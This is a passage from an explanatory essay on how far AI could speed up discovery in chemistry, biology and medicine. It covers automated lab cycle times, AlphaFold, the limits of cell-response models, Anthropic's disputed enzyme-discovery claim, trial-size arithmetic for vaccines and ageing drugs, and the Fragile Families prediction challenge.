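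The first round nearly failed because almost all of the 384 experiments contained two ingredients that react badly with each other. Neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed this beforehand, and human chemists found the cause by examining the products. Running hundreds of tests in parallel had not helped, because nearly all shared the same mistake. One experiment without that pair did work. The AI planned a second round without the pair, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, six of seven did, as UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* also reports.

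A better chemist might have predicted the problem and avoided one of the three rounds. The researchers think more computing power would fix some of the AI's weaknesses, though they don't claim it would have caught this problem.

### Where the time goes

The speed-up formula uses the length of each part of a cycle. At the published heating rates, an A-Lab sample takes about three hours to reach 1,000 °C, and it then stays at that temperature for four hours. The X-ray scan takes eight minutes. Suppose cooling takes five hours, mixing, drying, grinding and moving the sample take two hours in total, and the software takes one hour to interpret the result and plan the next recipe.

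| Stage | Hours | Share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1.0 | 7% |
| Handling | 2.0 | 13% |
| Reaction, including heating and cooling | 12.1 | 79% |
| Measurement | 0.1 | 1% |

With these figures, instant thinking would make the cycle only 1.07 times faster. Making handling and measurement instant too would raise that to only 1.26 times, because the furnace takes up most of the time. The A-Lab's advantage over people comes mainly from working on many samples at once. It averaged 21 experiments a day, whereas a person usually takes a day or two to do one or two, according to one of its developers in Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI*.

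In the Ginkgo experiment, by contrast, a round took about a month, and the 20-hour incubation was only 3% of that. If everything else had been instant, each round would have been about 36 times faster. But much of the rest was practical work, such as filling as many as 146 plates, buying ingredients and fixing solutions that clogged the process. The last three rounds took about 20 days each.

In the Google project, the AI spent three of the 31 days coming up with the idea and the first plan. Doing this instantly would have made the project 1.11 times faster. Waiting for people may have taken longer, since a week passed between the AI's proposal and the detailed plan for the first batch.

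A capable AI could therefore save a lot of time by managing a laboratory well. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks working out how a robot should perform one new experiment. AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL* describes an AI system that translates the scientist's request into instructions for the robot. At Radical AI, a company in New York, software reads papers and plans the next alloy while instruments are still measuring the last one. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the company makes and tests more than 25 alloys a day.

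### Smaller, parallel and simulated reactions

Shrinking reactions makes it possible to run far more of them. By October 2025, Molecule.one was running 12,000 a week, each about a microlitre in volume, according to its *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025). In an earlier project with OpenAI, Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds to improve a reaction that drug chemists often use. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* says the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. The project still took three months from first idea to finished paper, according to a Molecule.one insider in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*.

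A tiny reaction is a proxy for the larger one that people want, and it can mislead. When chemists repeated 14 of Maria's reactions by hand at normal scale, 11 improved and three did not. In the Ginkgo experiment, oxygen reached the mixtures less easily in small wells than in larger tubes. Of the six best mixtures, the one that made protein most cheaply in tubes produced the least protein in the smallest wells, so a laboratory that used only the small wells might have thrown it out.

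Some chemistry is fast enough for short cycles without this problem. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, an Arabic news report, describes PoLARIS, a system that makes light-emitting nanomaterials in droplets flowing through a tube. In a study published in May 2026, it ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, one every six minutes, adjusting the recipe as results came in. No furnace could work at that pace, so the speed of learning depends heavily on which material someone wants to make.

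Simulation can reduce the number of physical tests, provided that it captures what matters. In one study that Adesiji and colleagues cite, researchers looked for the toughest design of a small mechanical structure. They needed a tenth as many physical tests when they started from a computer simulation of the forces in the structure instead of from no knowledge.

Predicting how to make a material is harder. The A-Lab's targets came from calculations of stability, but Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link among them between calculated stability and success. Eleven of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow. A reaction's speed depends on the route from the ingredients to the product as well as on the product's stability. Two further targets formed when people ground up the failed samples and heated them again at higher temperatures. *From prediction to realization*, a review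 of AI in inorganic chemistry, reports that AI has identified millions of stable structures, but chemists had made only several hundred of them.

Companies are now paying for more laboratories to work through such lists. Periodic Labs, which prominent AI researchers founded in 2025, is building one. According to Reuters' *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials*, Amazon plans to spend up to $100 million on Lila Sciences' robotic laboratories, and Lila's chief executive calls "verification in reality" a bottleneck for AI-driven discovery. He says a trial impressed Amazon's staff, but his account is much weaker evidence than a published measurement.

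## Biology from stored data: protein structures and cell models

Biologists now often work from predicted protein structures without measuring them, whereas chemists still have to make a predicted material before they can use it. Many of the protein predictions come from AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that provides the strongest support for the claim that existing data can replace experiments.

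### What AlphaFold learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape is slow. In the most common method, they purify the protein, grow crystals of it and work out where the atoms are from how the crystals scatter X-rays. This can take months or years, and some proteins never form usable crystals.

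AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from the order of its amino acids. AlphaFold 2, the version that made it famous, appeared in 2020. It learned partly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have measured. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. Its managers estimate that repeating the work would cost about $100,000 per structure, or $17 billion in total. Training AlphaFold 2 took about eleven days.

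The other source was the amino acid sequences of more than two billion proteins from all kinds of organisms. These contain indirect evidence about shape. Suppose positions 12 and 57 of a protein touch when it folds. A mutation that puts a bulky amino acid at position 12 may ruin the protein unless another mutation puts a small one at position 57. Among related proteins from many species, the two positions will therefore tend to change together. Biologists can measure this in bits:

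shared information = sum over all combinations of p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is how often amino acids x and y occur together at the two positions. If half of the proteins have a bulky amino acid at position 12 and a small one at 57, and the other half have the reverse, each combination contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or half a bit, and the total is one bit. If the positions varied independently, the total would be zero. Positions can also vary together because the species share an ancestor, so AlphaFold had to learn from the measured structures which patterns indicate contact.

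Each of those sequences comes from an organism that could survive with it. The databases therefore partly record hundreds of millions of years of testing by natural selection, and AlphaFold needed them as well as the laboratories' fifty years of work.

### Which experiments it replaced

In 2021, DeepMind ran AlphaFold on almost every human protein. Experimental structures covered 17% of the amino acids in those proteins, and AlphaFold predicted positions for 58% with reasonable confidence. Much of the rest is in stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. A year later, DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. Laboratories add about 14,000 structures a year to the archive. At that rate, measuring 200 million would take about 14,000 years, though laboratories would not have tried to measure most of them.

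Biologists can also search these predictions by shape. Related proteins often keep similar shapes long after their sequences have diverged, so this can find relatives that a sequence search misses. Jennifer Doudna's team used AlphaFold 2 this way to find previously unknown versions of Cas13, an enzyme from a bacterial immune system, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute in California.

AlphaFold has not replaced experiments for work that requires an accurate structure. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with X-ray data. The most confident predictions had about twice the error of good experimental structures, and about a tenth of those predictions had errors large enough to mislead someone designing a drug. Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work, but AlphaFold usually predicts only one.

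Predicting whether two molecules will stick together is harder than predicting the shape of one. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an experiment in which Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside laboratories tested the designs and found working ones for 14 of the 15 targets.

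If each design independently has a 20% chance of working, a laboratory needs to test 14 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. It can test them all in one round, so prediction has cut this kind of work to very few rounds for most targets. Experiments are still needed, because even a design that binds perfectly may do nothing useful in a cell or may harm a patient.

### Why proteins were a good subject

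AlphaFold succeeded partly because the archive was large and partly because most protein families have many known members. AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

The question was also stable, because a protein usually folds the same way in any laboratory and any year. For many proteins, the order of the amino acids is enough to determine the shape. Christian Anfinsen showed this around 1960, when he unfolded an enzyme and it folded back into working form by itself.

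Finally, predictions were easy to check. Every two years since 1994, the organizers of the CASP contest have collected protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and asked competitors to predict them. The laboratories were making the measurements anyway, and there was little room for dispute about whose prediction was closest. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's typical error in the protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was almost three times as large.

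### Predicting how a cell responds

Cells are much harder to model from stored data than protein structures. When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into RNA, and biologists can now measure how much RNA from each gene a single cell contains. In a perturbation experiment, they turn one or two genes up or down and measure how the RNA from all the others changes. A model that could predict these changes would make many experiments unnecessary, including some in early drug discovery.

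Developers train such models on RNA measurements from millions of cells, much as language models train on text. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these models and two other neural networks. The data came from leukemia cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The researchers repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

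The models were compared with two simple rules. One predicts that nothing will change. The other adds the effects of changing each gene alone, on a logarithmic scale, so if turning up gene A doubles the RNA from some third gene, and turning up gene B quadruples it, then doing both should multiply it by eight. The additive rule uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors than it did on the 1,000 most active genes.

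The additive rule cannot predict when the combined effect of two genes will differ from the sum of their separate effects, which is where a good model would be most valuable. Among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, the team found 5,035 (about 4%) where the result clearly differed from the sum. None of the models identified these better than a rule that always predicts no change. The models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and they were usually wrong when they did.

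In a second test, the models that could attempt it predicted the effect of turning down single genes they had never seen perturbed. None was consistently more accurate than using the average effect in the training data as the prediction. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on perturbations in a different type of cell. Training on millions of unperturbed cells helped only a little.

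This can be understood as a problem of identifiability. Suppose that cells with a lot of RNA from gene A also have a lot from gene B. A may switch on B, B may switch on A, or a third gene may switch on both. Measurements of undisturbed cells can fit all three explanations, and millions more such measurements may not show which is right. If turning down A reduces B, the second explanation fails, and so does the third unless A also affects B. This is less of a problem for protein sequences, because each one has already passed a test of whether the protein works.

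### Replies and newer models

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. Some developers exclude cancer cells from training because they carry so many mutations. The team did ask the models' developers to check its code. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, also reports that a simple method beat the leading neural networks. *Systema*, another 2025 comparison, found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

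Defenders of the models reply that the result depends on the measure used. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, reports that the large models do better on some measures in several newer comparisons, and describes the question as unsettled.

The broadest test so far partly supports this reply. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tried 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures of success. Across all genes, the correlation between predicted and measured RNA was above 0.95 for most datasets. But most genes hardly respond to a perturbation, so a model can score well on this measure by predicting no change.

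Finding the genes that do change is harder. One method, PerturbNet, averaged 0.56 out of 1 on this task when the perturbed gene was a single one absent from its training data, while most others failed on several datasets. That is progress, but simple additive and linear rules often still gave the best overall predictions for pairs of genes when the training data included one or both genes perturbed separately. No method worked consistently when predicting how an effect would transfer to a new cell type.

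The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, has tried to create an equivalent of CASP for cells. For its first contest, which more than 1,200 teams entered, it measured the effects of turning down 300 genes in about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports better results at telling perturbations apart and at finding the genes that change, but says the models did not yet consistently beat naive rules on every measure. The winning team combined a neural network with ordinary statistics. *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), by the company Turbine, describes how a method from 1970 led for a while and finished 15th.

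The contest also had trouble with scoring. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that competitors could sometimes outscore the best models with transformed random data. Predicted protein structures are easy to compare with measured ones, but biologists have not agreed on what makes one predicted cell better than another.

Arc's second contest is a more useful test. Teams must predict how six types of cell respond when disturbed, having seen only undisturbed cells of those types, and Arc provides no special training data. Final entries were due on November 5, 2026. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) says the organizers would be "pleasantly surprised" if any model matched AlphaFold's breakthrough that year.

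### How much data would be enough?

Perhaps the models only need data on more perturbations. The largest collection that Li and colleagues used, Tahoe-100M, covers about 100 million cells and 379 drug treatments. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. If each perturbation needs 1,000 cells, as in Arc's first contest, turning down every gene separately in one type of cell would take about 20 million cells, or about a fifth of the number in Tahoe-100M.

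Testing all of the roughly 200 million possible pairs of genes, however, would require 200 billion cells, or 2,000 times as many as Tahoe-100M contains. This would cover only one type of cell at one moment. A good model would need only enough pairs to learn when the additive rule fails, because the rule already predicts most effects fairly well. A superintelligence might choose those pairs much better than people do.

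Cells also take time to respond. In their own drug tests, Li and colleagues let the cells settle for one or two days and then treated them for three or four. They could test over 100 drugs at once, so the delay limits the number of rounds much more than the number of tests. Current methods of measuring a cell's RNA destroy the cell, so nobody can collect some of the data modelers most want, such as comparisons of the same cell before and after treatment.

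### An enzyme system found in 21 hours

Stored DNA sequences, which greatly helped AlphaFold, may contain other discoveries. In spring 2026 Anthropic set up a biology laboratory to look for them. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the laboratory's first result in September. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial immune system they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA.

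The laboratory's scientists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes over 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 candidates, then narrowed these to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic says an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for such an analysis.

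Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described part of the system, the enzyme and the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic claims that Claude recognized the repeats, connected them with a neighboring gene and identified the three as one system.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same thing. He had shared drafts and analyses with Claude on a private account. He says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he cannot show that Anthropic took his work and does not claim it did so deliberately. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and earlier knowledge than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic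 replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Nobody has published evidence that settles this. The answer affects who deserves credit and how much we can infer about speed from the 21 hours. If Mestre's results reached the model somehow, or if experts steered the search closely, part of the work took place before the 21 hours began. But the sequences were public, so a sufficiently thorough reader could have found the pattern in them.

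Other biologists objected that finding a strange group of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does (*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, 2026). Anthropic's scientists had begun to do this by showing that the repeats produce several distinct short RNAs. They had not shown whether the enzyme uses these RNAs, or what the virus gains from them. Anthropic's page, last modified on October 28, still described the system's function as unknown.

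An earlier study of a similar enzyme suggests why function is hard to guess. *Bacteria encode hidden genes outside their genome; do we?* (2024) describes work by Samuel Sternberg and Stephen Tang at Columbia University on a bacterial defense system that contains a reverse transcriptase. Tang developed a way to capture the DNA that the enzyme makes, and found the same short sequence repeated many times. The two first suspected a faulty experiment, but the enzyme was repeatedly copying a loop of RNA. The joined copies formed a new gene, whose protein stops viruses from multiplying. Someone with only the stored sequence could have joined copies of it end to end and noticed the gene, but there was little reason to try this before the experiment, and it would have been one of many possible guesses.

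The history of CRISPR is more encouraging about what stored data can reveal. Japanese researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR in 1987. In 2005, several groups searched databases for the sequences between the repeats, found that some matched viruses, and proposed that bacteria use them to recognize infections. Experimenters confirmed this in 2007 by adding pieces of viral sequence to bacteria, which then resisted the virus. An AI could run the database search in minutes today, although in 1987 it would have found very few viral genomes to search. Bacteria and their viruses multiply within hours, so the experiment could also be fairly quick. Researchers needed another six years of laboratory work to edit genes in human cells with CRISPR.

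## Medicine: vaccine trials and drugs against ageing

A treatment that works in cells may still fail in people, so researchers usually give it to some volunteers and compare them with others who did not get it. In 2020, one such trial took less than four months to show that a new vaccine prevented Covid-19. By contrast, scientists proposed a trial about ten years ago to test whether a cheap diabetes drug slows ageing, and it has not started yet.

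### A vaccine designed in days

Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. The German company BioNTech dates its vaccine project from that day, and the American company Moderna had finalized the design of a similar vaccine by January 13. Both vaccines contain messenger RNA, which the body's cells use to make the virus's spike protein so that the immune system learns to recognize it. The designers could work this fast because biologists studying the related viruses behind SARS and MERS had already identified the spike as the best target and found two small changes that keep it in the right shape.

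BioNTech and its partner Pfizer gave volunteers the first doses in late April. In July they chose one of two versions that produced similar levels of antibodies, mainly because it caused milder side effects. The main trial began on July 27, the companies announced its success on November 9, and the United States authorized the vaccine on December 11. Thinking faster at the design stage would have saved a few days out of eleven months.

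The trial randomly assigned 43,548 people at 152 sites to two injections of either the vaccine or a saltwater placebo, three weeks apart. Researchers counted Covid-19 cases starting a week after the second dose. Among participants with no sign of earlier infection, they found 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, a reduction of 95%.

If the vaccine did nothing, each case would be equally likely in either group. If it prevented 95% of cases, about 20 out of every 21 would occur in the placebo group. The actual split provides about 123 bits of evidence that the vaccine prevented 95% of cases rather than none. Thirty cases would have provided about 22 bits, enough to convince almost anyone.

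The trial was quick partly because the disease was common. People in the placebo group were catching it at a rate of about 7% a year, so cases accumulated quickly in such a large trial. The vaccine also had a large effect and began to work about 12 days after the first dose. The companies ran the usual three phases of testing as one continuous trial and began mass production before they knew the result.

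By November, the companies were waiting more for safety data than for infections, because American regulators wanted half of the participants followed for at least two months after their second dose. But the trial was still too small to detect very rare harms. In 2021, after millions of doses, doctors found that the vaccine occasionally causes inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men.

Reasoning could not safely have replaced the trial. CureVac, another German company, made a messenger RNA vaccine for the same protein with the same two changes, but in its 2021 trial the vaccine prevented only 48% of cases. CureVac had used a lower dose and left out a chemical modification that the other two companies used, and new variants of the virus were spreading by then.

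Deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus might have saved more time. In 2021, British researchers did this with 36 young people to study the disease, and about half became infected. If researchers had done the same with vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers in 2020, a few dozen people might have been enough to show within weeks that the vaccine worked. But researchers would have learned little from such a trial about older people or uncommon side effects.

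### How many events a trial needs

Many trials work by counting events, such as infections, heart attacks or deaths. The number they need depends mainly on the size of the effect:

events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events among treated people divided by the rate among untreated people.

The formula follows from the random error in counting. If D events fall about equally into two groups of the same size, the random error in the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts is about 2/√D. A result usually counts as significant if the measured effect is at least 1.96 times this error. To have an 80% chance of that, the true effect must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the error. So the absolute value of ln HR must be about 2.8 × 2/√D, and solving for D gives the formula.

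For a 20% reduction, the hazard ratio (HR) is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 events. (A table in *An approach to trial design and analysis* gives 632.) The table below shows roughly how long the trial would take to reach that number if about 2% of participants had an event each year.

| Reduction in events | Events needed | With 10,000 people | With 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,825 | 14 years | 17 months |
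| 20% | 630 | 3 years | 4 months |
| 50% | 65 | 4 months | 12 days |

For a 95% reduction like the vaccine's, the formula gives only four events, although it is unreliable for such small numbers.

A trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide in people with heart disease had almost exactly the event rate assumed in the table. It followed 17,604 people for an average of 40 months and recorded 1,270 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, with 20% fewer in the treated group. The trial recorded about twice as many events as the formula requires because its planners wanted a better chance of detecting a slightly smaller effect.

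Enrolling more people shortens the time needed to count enough events, but it does not make a drug act sooner. The formula assumes that the drug works equally well from the first day. Suppose instead that a drug against ageing has no effect on disease for two years, and researchers count only events after that. The trial would take a little over five years with 10,000 people, about two years and four months with 100,000, and still two years and twelve days with a million.

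### Testing whether a drug slows ageing

The trial that has not started is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin). Metformin is a diabetes drug doctors have prescribed for more than 60 years. Because deaths alone would accumulate slowly, the researchers also plan to count several age-related diseases, including cancer, stroke, heart failure and dementia. Kritchevsky, Zamora and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials*, report that TAME would need 3,000 people for five years to detect a 20% reduction in these events. By the formula above, that is enough if about 4% of participants have an event each year, which is plausible because they would be 65 to 79 years old.

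The American Federation for Aging Research's *The TAME Trial* now gives the length of the metformin trial as six years and still includes an appeal for donors. The search for funding has therefore lasted longer than the trial would have. Metformin is cheap and off patent, so drug companies have little reason to pay for the trial.

The US government is funding a different trial, VITAL-H. According to Texas Public Radio (2026), it will enroll 726 people in their sixties and has up to $38 million. It will compare a placebo with three existing drugs: semaglutide, the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, and rapamycin, which doctors use to suppress the immune system. Rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice in a 2009 study, though the benefits in small monkeys were weaker than some researchers had expected. The San Antonio Report says the trial should start in late 2026 or early 2027 and participants will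 take the drugs for three years, so results are unlikely before 2030.

VITAL-H is much too small to test the drugs by counting how many people fall ill. With four equal groups, each comparison between a drug and the placebo involves about 360 people. If 2% of them fell ill each year, there would be about 22 cases in three years, and the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about 70% or more. The researchers will instead measure "intrinsic capacity", a combination of physical and mental abilities such as strength, hearing and memory. This provides information about every participant, including those who stay healthy. But it is a proxy, and nobody knows how well a drug's effect on it over three years predicts how long people will stay healthy.

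### Proxy outcomes that worked and one that killed people

Bone density is a fairly good proxy for fractures. Older people with weak bones break them more often. A trial that counts fractures needs many participants, but a scan can measure everyone's bone density. Drugs that increase bone density have generally reduced fractures too. Kritchevsky and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the FDA, the American drug regulator, was in its final review of bone density as a substitute for fractures. But the proxy has failed at least once. In a four-year trial published in 1990, fluoride increased the density of women's spines by 35% without reducing fractures there, and women who took it had more fractures elsewhere, apparently because the new bone was weak.

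Irregular heartbeats were a much worse proxy. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. An American trial then tested whether two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, saved lives. It included only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. After about ten months, the death rate among patients on the drugs was more than double the rate among those on a placebo (63 of 755 compared with 26 of 743).

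An AI that had read everything doctors knew about irregular heartbeats in 1985 could still have recommended the drugs. Observations of untreated patients could show that those with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, but not whether suppressing the irregular heartbeats with a particular drug would prevent deaths. Predicting the effects of turning down a gene is difficult for the same reason when the only measurements come from undisturbed cells.

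Researchers on ageing would like a proxy as useful as blood pressure is for heart disease. The FDA expects evidence from several trials that a drug's effect on a proxy predicts its effect on patients' health. Kritchevsky and colleagues think a proxy for ageing is unlikely to win acceptance until a trial that measures health directly has shown that some drug works, but researchers want the proxy because such trials are so slow. In their survey of experts, 94% agreed that no single biological measurement could prove that a treatment slowed ageing.

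Existing data may help to find a proxy for long-term health. *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* (Leslie, 2026) describes a team that will search data and tissue samples from earlier trials of four drugs, including metformin and rapamycin, for measurements that changed with treatment. Another team is using large health datasets to develop a score that predicts illness and death over the next 20 years. A superintelligence would probably analyse these data much better than people can, and could start immediately. It might find a good proxy, but it would still need trials to show that changing the proxy with a new drug makes people healthier.

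### Rentosertib, a drug designed with AI

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and patients typically die within two to four years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks it. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On the highest daily dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while in the placebo group it fell by 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial measured lung capacity, which is a proxy for survival.

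Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July that it was starting a phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The trial will give 320 patients rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, so it cannot finish before mid-2027, and it will probably finish later because recruiting patients takes time.

The company says finding a promising drug usually takes 12 to 18 months with its AI, instead of two and a half to four years. It picked rentosertib for development in early 2021, so later testing will have taken at least six and a half years. If the company's general figures apply to this drug, AI has made the whole project 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that AI may make promising molecules much easier to find but does little to shorten the work of proving that they help patients. AI could help more by choosing drugs that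 are less likely to fail, since about nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market and each failure takes years.

Insilico also thinks rentosertib might slow ageing. In September 2026, researchers reported results from "ageing clocks", computer models that estimate a person's age or risk of death from a blood sample. Hindustan Times' *The evolving science around longevity, and its unknowns* reports that four clocks trained to recognize age estimated that patients on the highest dose were about three years younger after four weeks. But two clocks trained to predict illness and death showed no real change.

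This may be another misleading proxy. A model trained to guess people's ages from photographs would learn that gray hair is a sign of age, so it would guess lower ages for people who dyed their hair. Clocks trained on later illness and death are less vulnerable to this problem, and those were the clocks whose readings did not change. According to the trial's paper, it is also unclear whether the drug slowed ageing or just treated the patients' lungs. Insilico has not tested the drug's effect on ageing in healthy people, and the cardiologist Eric Topol says in Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows* that there is not yet a definitive trial.

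### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei thinks powerful AI could nevertheless achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, and perhaps double the human lifespan. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as CRISPR and messenger RNA vaccines. He argues that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers make many of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many could have come years earlier. Most do not depend on each other, so AI could work on them in parallel.

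His evidence is suggestive but weaker than he makes it sound. Successful researchers also attract more money, equipment and students, so their repeated success is not purely a sign of skill. His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which biologists took about 25 years to turn into a tool for editing genes. But they spent part of that time collecting the viral genomes they needed to understand CRISPR.

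Besides slow experiments and missing data, Amodei lists three other limits on what intelligence can do:

- **Complexity:** even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints:** laws, habits and governments slow things down, and an AI that shares our values would respect many of these limits.
- **The laws of physics:** nothing travels faster than light, for example.

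He is very skeptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and too many would have to work the first time. But he is open to the idea that it could achieve a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because it could pursue so many projects at once.

He blames the slowness of clinical trials partly on bureaucracy, but mostly on drugs that barely work. The event formula supports this, since detecting a halving of the disease rate takes about a tenth as many events as detecting a 20% reduction. He also says that the Covid-19 vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. That would have been possible in principle. The vaccine trial began counting cases four weeks after the first dose, and if everyone had already been enrolled, it would have recorded about 25 cases a week in the placebo group. Two months would have been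 enough to show that the vaccine worked, but would have left only about a month after the second dose to look for side effects.

In an interview in early 2026, Amodei guessed that better drugs might shorten clinical trials to a year. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. Marginal Revolution's 2026 extract from the essay gives some of her reasons. Trials cost so much that companies avoid some diseases even when they have good ways to test drugs in the laboratory. It takes time to recruit a thousand patients at ten sites and to work out what regulators want. AI also needs detailed data from small human trials before it can design better drugs. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen had similarly expected slower progress than Amodei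 did, because of human failings and institutions.

TAME's ten-year wait for money is good evidence for Teslo's view. But better organization and the wealth that powerful AI might create could remove much of that kind of delay. A reader replied to her on Asimov Press's website that if a new drug made every patient with a chronic disease perfectly healthy within months, nobody would need 15 years of studies to see that it worked. The reader is right about the benefits, but some harms might take years to appear.

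How long it takes to test a drug against ageing depends largely on whether the drug reverses ageing or only slows it. If a drug made 80-year-olds as strong and quick-witted as 60-year-olds, researchers would notice within months. If it only slowed ageing by 10%, a healthy 60-year-old who took it for a year would end up about five weeks younger than they would otherwise have been, and no current measurement could reliably detect that in one person. A trial like TAME could give a useful answer on whether a drug slows ageing in about six years. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines do so, which might be true if it gave a drug to 20-year-olds and followed them until they died.

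## Human behaviour: predicting lives and changing minds

Researchers need years to learn whether a drug slows ageing, but they can learn what people think within minutes by asking them. People have also left an enormous written record of what they say and do. An AI might use that record to predict how people will behave, or it might learn how to change people's minds by talking to them and learning from their replies. Predicting one person's life has proved very hard, even with detailed data. Learning to persuade may be much quicker than learning chemistry or medicine.

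### 160 attempts to predict the same lives

In 2017 a group led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik ran the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to see how well researchers could predict people's lives from existing data. The data came from a study of families with a child born in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the parents, the children's teachers and eventually the children themselves. They had also visited the children's homes and given the children vocabulary tests.

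*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a contest to predict what happened to families. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They predicted six facts about the family when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been short of necessities or lost its home, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organizers released the answers for half of the families for the teams to train their programs on, and kept the rest to score the predictions.

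The score for each outcome was

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

so 0 means no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for shortages of necessities, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For grades the best score was 0.19. Since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9, the winning team's typical error was only 10% smaller than if it had guessed the average grade for every child.

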